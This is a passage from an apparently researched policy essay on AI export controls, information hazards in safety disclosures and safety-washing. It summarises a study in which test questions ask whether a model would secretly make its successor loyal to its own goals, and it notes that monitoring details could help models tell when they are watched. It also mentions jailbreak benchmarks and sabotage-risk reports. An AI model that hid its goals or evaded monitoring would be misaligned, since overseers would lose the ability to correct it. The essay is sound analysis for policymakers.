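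The technology publication The Information gave a different account a week later. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells, the family the GB300 belongs to, and combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough. Moonshot could have used both these chips and others in Thailand, but neither account confirms the other.

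Moonshot does not appear to have answered the claim about Thailand, and it did not respond when reporters asked about Kratsios's post. Two days before the post, its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied a separate accusation that the company distilled American models. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

Even if the claim is true, Moonshot may not have evaded any identity check. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Fist and colleagues describe foreign cloud services as a legal route to American chips. A Thai company with its own Nvidia servers could perhaps have rented them to Moonshot openly. Acquiring the servers would be different,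 because the US bars the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. The case therefore shows a gap in the rules more clearly than it shows that a determined customer can defeat a check.

Financing documents that Bloomberg saw in November 2026 give a better picture of how intermediaries can hide a customer. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where that company got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

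The August deal came too late to explain how Moonshot trained K3. It also involved servers already in China, where an American cloud company's identity checks would have made no difference. But if the documents are accurate, the deal shows how controls can still limit developers who evade them, by raising the price of computing power. The rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% above the American rate. A developer paying that premium gets less than a quarter of the computing power that the same money would buy in the United States.

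Evading checks on model access is probably much cheaper. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It began checking some users' identities two months later. If each account had needed a different person's passport, and people had been willing to lend theirs for $50, the total cost would have been $1.2 million. That is a small sum for Moonshot, which was seeking funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion. The check might still have helped, because recruiting 24,000 people in secret is hard.

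### Customers who are not worth checking

Banks have long turned away lawful customers to avoid the trouble of checking them. When a bank ends or restricts its business with a whole category of customers to avoid risk, instead of managing it case by case, regulators call this de-risking. A provider that thinks only of its own profit will keep a customer when

m > c + q × L

where m is the yearly profit from the customer, c is the yearly cost of checking them, q is the chance that they cause a violation anyway, and L is the resulting penalty. Suppose a small charity in Somalia spends $2,000 a year on an AI model and the provider keeps half of that as profit. If an employee needs eight hours to identify the charity's trustees, at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, the check costs $1,600. The provider loses money on the charity even if q is zero. Governments also punish providers for accepting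 the wrong customer but seldom for rejecting the right one.

The World Bank surveyed the results in banking in 2015. About half of the national banking authorities and 75% of the large international banks that replied reported a decline in correspondent banking, in which a large bank handles international payments for a smaller foreign one. The Caribbean seemed the worst-affected region. In a separate World Bank survey of remittance firms, which migrants use to send money home, 28% of the firms that replied and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services.

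Charities had similar trouble, partly because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists until 2016. In 2014 the FATF told banks that its standards did not require them to cut off whole classes of customers, but banks that cut them off anyway avoided the work of checking them and the risk of a fine.

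These surveys don't show how many closures identity rules caused. Banks also cited low profits and sanctions, and a remittance firm that had lost its account had more reason to reply than one that hadn't. Still, as the inequality predicts, the customers who lost access were mostly those who brought banks little profit and were expensive to check.

AI rules can create the same incentive. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the 2024 cloud proposal would have required American providers to reject customers they could not verify. They would also have had to drop a foreign reseller if keeping it increased the risk of malicious use, even without proof that the reseller had broken a rule. The easiest way to comply would have been to drop small resellers in unfamiliar countries, along with all their customers. The Commerce Secretary could also have restricted access for an entire country,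 including its lawful users.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, creates this incentive for the companies that supply AI chips and the data centres that use them. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will give remote access to a large amount of computing power to companies based in or owned from China or another country under a US arms embargo. They must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it counts as a warning sign if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information. A small operator in Malaysia with poor records could lose its supplier even if all its customers are harmless.

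The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. Nvidia's older H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the limit as a single total shared by all restricted customers. If so, 95 small Chinese-owned businesses renting eight chips each would together exceed it. An operator near the limit would have reason to turn away the smallest customers and save its capacity for a larger one. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether operators are doing this.

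The direct users of AI models who most resemble the banks' rejected customers are probably refugees with expired passports, researchers without an institution, and small organisations in countries at war or under sanctions. They are better off than someone who loses a bank account, because they can use weaker or open models, and OpenAI users who fail a check keep their existing access. The FATF lets banks use simpler checks for low-risk customers, and an AI company could do the same, for instance by accepting a letter from a known charity. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help people the software rejects by mistake.

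### How much switching would cancel the benefit

Total customer losses say little about security, because what matters is who leaves. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are planning serious harm. Without identity checks, it notices and stops 20 of the 100 from their behaviour. With checks, it would stop 50 if they all stayed. Let s be the share of dangerous customers who leave because of the checks, and z the share of those leavers whom something stops elsewhere. The checks are useless when

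50(1 − s) + 100 × s × z = 20

assuming that they still stop half of the dangerous customers who stay. The break-even share is therefore

s = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.5 − z)

If nobody stops the leavers, z is zero and the break-even is 60%.

Sixty departures would be 0.06% of the provider's customers, too few to notice in its sales figures. If a tenth of the lawful customers left and all the dangerous ones stayed, the provider would lose 9,990 customers but keep the full security benefit. The break-even share also depends on how well the provider spotted abuse before it introduced the checks. If it already stopped 40 of the 100 dangerous customers by monitoring their behaviour, the checks would become useless once 20% of the dangerous customers left.

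Dangerous customers who leave may do less harm elsewhere even if nobody catches them, because they pay more or get weaker tools. If that prevents a fifth of the harm they would have done, z is effectively 0.2 and the break-even share rises to 100%, so the checks would do some good unless every dangerous customer left. The case for identity checks therefore depends heavily on how poor these customers' alternatives are.

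### Narrowing the exits

A customer that needs thousands of advanced chips still can't easily avoid identity checks by going elsewhere. If The Information's account is right, Moonshot had to link separate data centres because no Chinese provider had enough Blackwell chips, and buyers of large servers with Chinese chips reportedly waited up to six months. But someone who rents one server for hacking, or asks a chatbot about a pathogen, has many more alternatives, so scarcity does little to stop people from avoiding the broad checks, which intrude on the most people.

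The restrictions may also lead the alternatives to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting China out pushes it to build its own technology, and The Next Web cites a data centre where the Chinese company Z.ai uses only Chinese chips. Huang has an interest in this argument because he wants to sell chips to China, but American identity rules would not apply to such a data centre.

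Governments can leave users fewer places to avoid identity checks by acting together. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would then share selected information with one another. Allies might accept this more readily than having their developers report directly to Washington. The arrangement would be slow to negotiate, though, and the United States had already struggled to get Japan and the Netherlands to match its controls on chip-making equipment.

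The November 2026 rule relies instead on American control of the chips. It applies to data centres outside the United States and adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Officials will consider how well each country cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Thai university's application could therefore suffer if its government cooperates poorly. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, which gives some support to the French experts' fear of American dominance.

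The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed that bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule came out. If a court strikes the rule down, the route through Thailand could reopen.

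Supporters can also argue that checks are worthwhile even if they only delay people. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which they said left the United States about four months to prepare. They want defenders to use that time to find and repair flaws in widely used software. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month delay would leave attackers with 27% fewer to exploit. The same delay would achieve much less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

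## Dangerous information in safety disclosures

Defenders can fix a flaw only if they know about it, but attackers may read the same report. Developers take this risk whenever they publish safety information, whether or not a law requires them to.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm or help someone do harm. The definition doesn't cover false information, such as a safety report that wrongly reassures its readers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a skilled person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a dangerous possibility that is already public. Attackers must work out which of many ways to do harm is best,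 and a careful public discussion of a society's worst weaknesses can save them that work.

Bostrom's catalogue also includes embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property. Lawmakers should treat these separately from dangers to the public, because a disclosure can hurt a company without hurting anyone else. Suppose a developer wants to cut three sentences from a safety report. The first describes a cheap way to train models, and publishing it would give away a trade secret. The second admits that staff skipped a test, which would embarrass the developer. The third explains how to get a hazardous answer past the model's filter. Only the third is an information hazard in the narrower sense of a danger to other people.

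Fear of embarrassment can still make the public less safe. Bostrom cites a study that found signs that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose test results may similarly deter some developers from testing rigorously.

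Society bears compliance costs even if AI is harmless, but information hazards do damage mostly if AI is dangerous. Suppose dangerous leaks reduce the disclosure rule's value in the earlier worked example by 10 units, but only in the severe future. The rule then beats inaction once the chance of severe risk is above about 9%, instead of the 37.5% needed when the same loss occurred in both futures. A rule that causes dangerous leaks could therefore still be low-regret, but it would protect people less in the severe future, when they would most need protection.

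### Guidance for misuse

The best-known example comes from drug discovery. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short commentary about software that Urbina and Ekins's company normally used to design medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on threats from new chemical and biological technology, and the two men wondered whether the software could design poisons. They changed its scoring to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

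Ekins reported in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold in less than six hours. They included a notorious nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the work took only a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac.

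The team published the idea but withheld the details of its method from everyone except the journal's reviewers. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more of it. These cuts reduced the data hazard but left the idea and attention hazards. The commentary prompted briefings at the White House, a call from the FBI and heavy press coverage. Ekins credits it with getting more people to engage with the problem, but also asks whether it should have been published at all.

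The experiment shows that software can quickly suggest dangerous molecules, but the team did not make or test any of them, and a suggested molecule is still a long way from a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that ideas that look possible in theory have repeatedly proved impractical in real weapons programmes. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the software could still speed up the work. Neither Ekins nor the magazine reports that the commentary helped anyone make a weapon.

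Researchers who test AI models on biology differ in how much of their test material they publish. Wintermute and colleagues kept almost all their tasks secret, while Weidener and colleagues published every prompt. OpenAI reported how a deliberately modified gpt-oss compared with other models in biological ability. Such a comparison can inform policymakers without giving anyone a laboratory method. The hazard therefore depends more on how much detail a developer publishes than on whether it publishes at all.

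### Help for rivals

A disclosure can also speed up competitors. In 2022 DeepMind published a paper on its Chinchilla model that showed how to divide a computing budget between a model's size and its training data. This may have increased the number of organisations able to build powerful models. The paper was about capabilities, but safety research can overlap with capabilities research. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for aligning a model, or making it behave as intended, both helps reduce risk and improves what the model can do.

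A competitor's progress is an information hazard only if it leaves the public worse off. If a careless company learns how to make its model safer, the public gains, and only the company that gave up its advantage loses. The danger is that disclosure could bring powerful models before governments and researchers are ready for them. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* accepts this risk and still favours sharing information about what models can and can't do. It expresses more hesitation about deliberately improving AI agents. A disclosure rule could draw the same distinction by requiring developers to report what a model can do but not how they trained it.

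Fist and colleagues think rivals would learn little from the disclosures they recommend. They argue that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between companies or countries. They make an exception for new breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies lack.

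This is plausible for general trends, but it depends on a judgement about what secretive companies know. Fist and colleagues also want American intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from spies, because research advances will become more valuable to rivals as AI automates more of the work. The exception could therefore become large. Their argument also applies only to well-staffed laboratories, because an amateur who wants to make a poison doesn't know what a frontier company knows.

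### Weak defences

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from people. Companies need to share information about safety hazards to learn from one another's accidents. Sharing information about security flaws is riskier, and Wei and Heim think sharing information about misuse may be too. They do not estimate how much harm such sharing has caused.

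Kolt and colleagues would give some security information only to the government. Their list includes known flaws in the software used to build a model, the developer's reasons for using that software anyway, and the locations of the data centres where it trains the model.

Many findings help attackers as well as legitimate users and developers. The refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues published for different models help biologists choose a tool and help developers correct their filters. They also show an attacker which models to try first, although anyone could learn much the same in an afternoon by asking the models.

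Publishing a flaw is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it, so Longpre and colleagues would usually keep flaws confidential for up to 90 days. This delay works for hosted models, but a way to bypass an open-weight model's safeguards may remain useful to attackers for as long as people run downloaded copies.

### What later models learn

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes published safety tests, so a model may have seen the questions before anyone tests it. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions this kind of contamination as one reason laboratories may keep safety work private.

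Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model trained on the answers to a test of hazardous knowledge will score higher, and testers may overrate its ability to solve new problems. Training on the approved answers to a test of behaviour will make a model look safer. Suppose a model would choose a harmful action in 30% of new situations but has learned the safe answers to half the questions on a published test. It will choose a harmful action in only 15% of the test questions, and its developer may release it because of that result.

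Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they call the first controlled study of how writing about AI affects the models trained on it. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model received ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another received text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic text the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

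The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's goals instead of the developers'. The synthetic texts described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the texts didn't describe.

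| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the synthetic texts | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The texts about bad behaviour raised the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points on the situations they covered, but not on the held-back questions. A tester who used only the covered situations would have concluded that the model had become worse in general. This is only indirect evidence about contamination, because the texts described similar situations and did not reproduce the test questions. Still, it shows why testers need some unpublished questions. The texts about good behaviour improved the answers to both sets, so contamination alone can't explain their effect.

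Tice and colleagues released their questions and synthetic texts so that others could build on the work. About half of the nearly 15 million texts describe misbehaving AI. Developers who want to use the test will have to keep this material out of their training data.

The experiment also partly supports the fear that models learn to misbehave from accounts of misbehaving AI. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced harmful choices, which suggests that existing writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so safety reports may account for very little of the difference. The synthetic texts about bad behaviour totalled about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to about 37,000 long safety reports, assuming 150,000 tokens each.

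The effect of the bad examples also changed with further training. After the main training, developers normally train a model again to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model with the bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. However, some models that received the bad examples only near the end of their main training remained worse even after this second stage.

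These models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world.

Even if the results carry over, they are a better argument for changing the training data than for secrecy. Adding good examples reduced harmful choices far more than removing discussion of AI did. After further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Developers can also filter incident reports out of their own training data, though they can't make others do so. The case for withholding may be strongest for detailed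 descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which Tice and colleagues think could help later models infer when someone is watching.

### The price of secrecy

Secrecy leaves defenders and the public ignorant of risks they could prepare for. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models and found that the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that companies should disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that people have longer to prepare.

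Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They argue that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but might have done significant harm. A warning could help the owners of vulnerable software even if it didn't identify any individual flaws, because they could hire staff and prepare to install fixes quickly.

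Companies also lose from one another's secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that a company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer, and that researchers waste effort repeating one another's work. It cites an April 2025 study in which self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons.

Hiding something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom recalls *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A blacked-out paragraph in a safety report may show an attacker where to look, although some companies may black out text only to hide weak safety practices.

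### Dividing one finding

Developers can also send different facts to different recipients. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, only the government would learn how a developer built its model. The government, independent experts and other developers would learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. The state laws on frontier AI already require some publication, so a complete version of the scheme would need to add a category for the public.

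Suppose a developer finds that its model gives novices substantial help with a difficult laboratory step in work on a dangerous pathogen. It could divide the finding as follows:

| What the developer knows | Public | Government | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps with hazardous laboratory work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much more it helps than a search engine | In broad terms | Full results | Full results |
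| Which pathogen and which step | No | Biosecurity specialists only | General category only |
| The test questions and the model's answers | No | Biosecurity specialists only | No |
| How testers got past the filter | In general terms, after the developer fixes it | At once | At once |
| How the developer trained the model | No | Yes | No |

This division is stricter than the biosecurity examples in Kolt and colleagues. Those examples would let other developers and experts see results on whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents. Other developers need to know that a model can identify these agents so they can test their own models, but they don't need the list of agents it produced.

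A hospital or a legislator could learn from the public version how seriously the developer takes the risk, but they would have no way to check it. Independent biosecurity experts could check it for them if they saw the same details as the government's specialists and published their overall judgement.

Making developers contribute before they receive anything discourages free-riding, but it also withholds warnings from companies that stay out, which may need them most. A careless company could also join by contributing a few minor findings and then receive much more sensitive ones. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some reports to protect their reputations, but concede that readers may be able to guess the name from the kind of test. This would often be easy because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

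### Confidential stores as targets

The security of a confidential report depends on where its recipient keeps it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could intercept reports and that intended recipients could misuse them. A government office that collected the most dangerous findings from every frontier developer would be a more valuable target than any one of those companies.

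In January 2024 someone broke into a government store of this kind, an online system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but warned the plants that the intruder might have had access to it.

Each extra copy adds to the risk. If n organisations hold the same secret, and each has an independent chance p of a breach in a given year, the chance that the secret leaks is

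1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a secret that only the developer holds has a 1% chance of leaking. If three state governments and the European AI Office hold it too, the chance is almost 5%. Reports that contain only summaries limit the damage from a breach. The added risk from each holder is also a reason to send detailed findings to one federal office, as Winter and Bullock prefer, instead of to several states.

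A store of information can do harm even if nobody breaks into it. Bostrom points out that a government database may work exactly as intended and still serve a harmful purpose, perhaps under a later government that inherits it. He was writing about personal data, but the concern also applies to a collection of reports on how AI models can help with hacking. A government's own hackers would find the reports useful, and they might prefer that companies left some flaws unrepaired.

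Developers will also report less if they expect punishment. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and penalising them. Their model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed over to NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity to people who report incidents. Illinois, by contrast, sends AI incident reports to its Attorney General as well as its emergency agency, so a developer may worry that a candid report will be used as evidence against it.

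Officials could avoid making copies by reading the most hazardous details at the developer's offices and taking away only their conclusions. Fist and colleagues already want government testers to work inside frontier companies. But the government would then depend on the developer to keep the full record, and the developer might have reason to alter or delete it after a serious incident.

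## Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work or commitments as safety progress when they reduce risk little or not at all. Some safety disclosures contain nothing that would help an attacker but don't make anyone safer either.

A developer that adds a filter to block requests for help with weapons is safety-washing if it keeps presenting the filter as protection without evidence that it stops anyone. This applies even if its staff sincerely believe in the filter, because the public gets the same false impression. The term doesn't cover honest failure, where the developer admits that the filter doesn't work, or advertising, where it boasts about a filter that does.

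The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. A false claim about reducing catastrophic AI risk may survive much longer than one about emissions, because outsiders can in principle measure emissions, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety team has prevented.

False assurance does harm because it gives customers and officials less reason to watch a company that seems to have its risks under control. Lawmakers may also see less need for stronger rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public promise can create an illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

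Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI accident is 10%, and a proposed audit law would cut it to 6%. The law has an even chance of passing, so the expected risk is 8%. Companies then sign a pledge that cuts the risk to 9% if there is no law and adds nothing if there is one. If the pledge reassures lawmakers, and the law's chance of passing falls to b, the expected risk in per cent becomes

6b + 9(1 − b) = 9 − 3b

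which is above 8 once b is below a third. A pledge that does some good by itself can therefore leave society less safe. It could also have the opposite effect, by giving lawmakers a text to copy.

Safety-washing also draws effort towards improvements that are easy to show. A developer can quickly raise its model's refusal rate and publish the figure, but Weidener and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not necessarily the best at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

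Most of this harm occurs only if AI is dangerous. If it isn't, an empty pledge wastes a little staff time and misleads some customers. That makes the harm easy to overlook, because a pledge that takes little effort and changes nothing looks like an ideal low-regret measure.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A model's score on a "safety" benchmark may rise only because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how often this happens.

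They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This gave each model a single capability score,

capability score of model i = Σ_j (B_ij × w_j)

where B_ij is model i's standardised score on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is reversed.

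For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
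| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity questions | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study mostly tracked general ability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then report the gain as safety progress. On some other benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. These results are more worrying for safety, and they point to problems that training larger models is unlikely to solve by itself.

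The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy and is better when lower. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model scores much better only because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, results on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

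A property that correlates highly with general capabilities can still matter for safety. If a model gives fewer false answers about medicine, patients benefit whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues object that larger models would have brought this benefit anyway, along with more knowledge of weapons, so money spent on it in the name of safety adds little. The same baseline problem arises when a law requires tests a company already runs.

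The study shows that there is an opportunity for safety-washing but does not measure how often it happens. In their one example, Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported a gain on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison. They also suggest motives, such as public relations and the wish to please funders of safety research, but did not measure these. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

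By contrast, Tice and colleagues achieved their improvement with examples of well-behaved AI, and ability scores fell slightly. Greater general ability therefore can't explain the improvement, so they could fairly call it progress on safety.

### The record of the 2023 commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed a year later. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws.

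Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

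The companies were most reliable at keeping promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks, and the paper contradicts itself on which is correct. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but most of the eight companies that made no such models passed automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%.

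A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. OpenAI might have done the same things without signing, so a high score doesn't prove that the commitments worked.

Better evidence of safety-washing comes from companies that claimed to have kept a promise without showing that they had. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward programme for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for the programme.

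The commitments' wording made such claims easy to make. "Protecting children" could mean almost anything, and no commitment stated how much testing was enough. The September 2023 version applied to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company making the promise, so, read literally, it did not cover any model the company already had.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened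 or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers the prevention of extreme outcomes such as humans losing control of AI. No company got a higher grade for existential safety. We would expect this gap if companies put their effort into whatever is easy to show, but also if preventing loss of control is much harder than writing about it, so we can't tell from the grades alone which is true.

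Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. An index can also encourage safety-washing if companies care about their grades. The institute publishes advice on how each company could improve its score "with relatively modest effort", and some of the steps it suggests, such as publishing a framework, would take much less work than building a safer model.

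### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

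Anthropic dropped this pledge on February 24, 2026. It now lists safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. It also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. The US government had moved slowly on AI safety. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

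*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds two more of the company's arguments. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This second problem affects any promise where the company that would bear the burden also decides whether the promise has been triggered.

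The timing of some changes supports the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out. A model that crossed it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, according to its own log of changes. The standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. In its defence, Anthropic published both changes and released a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the old policy did not require one.

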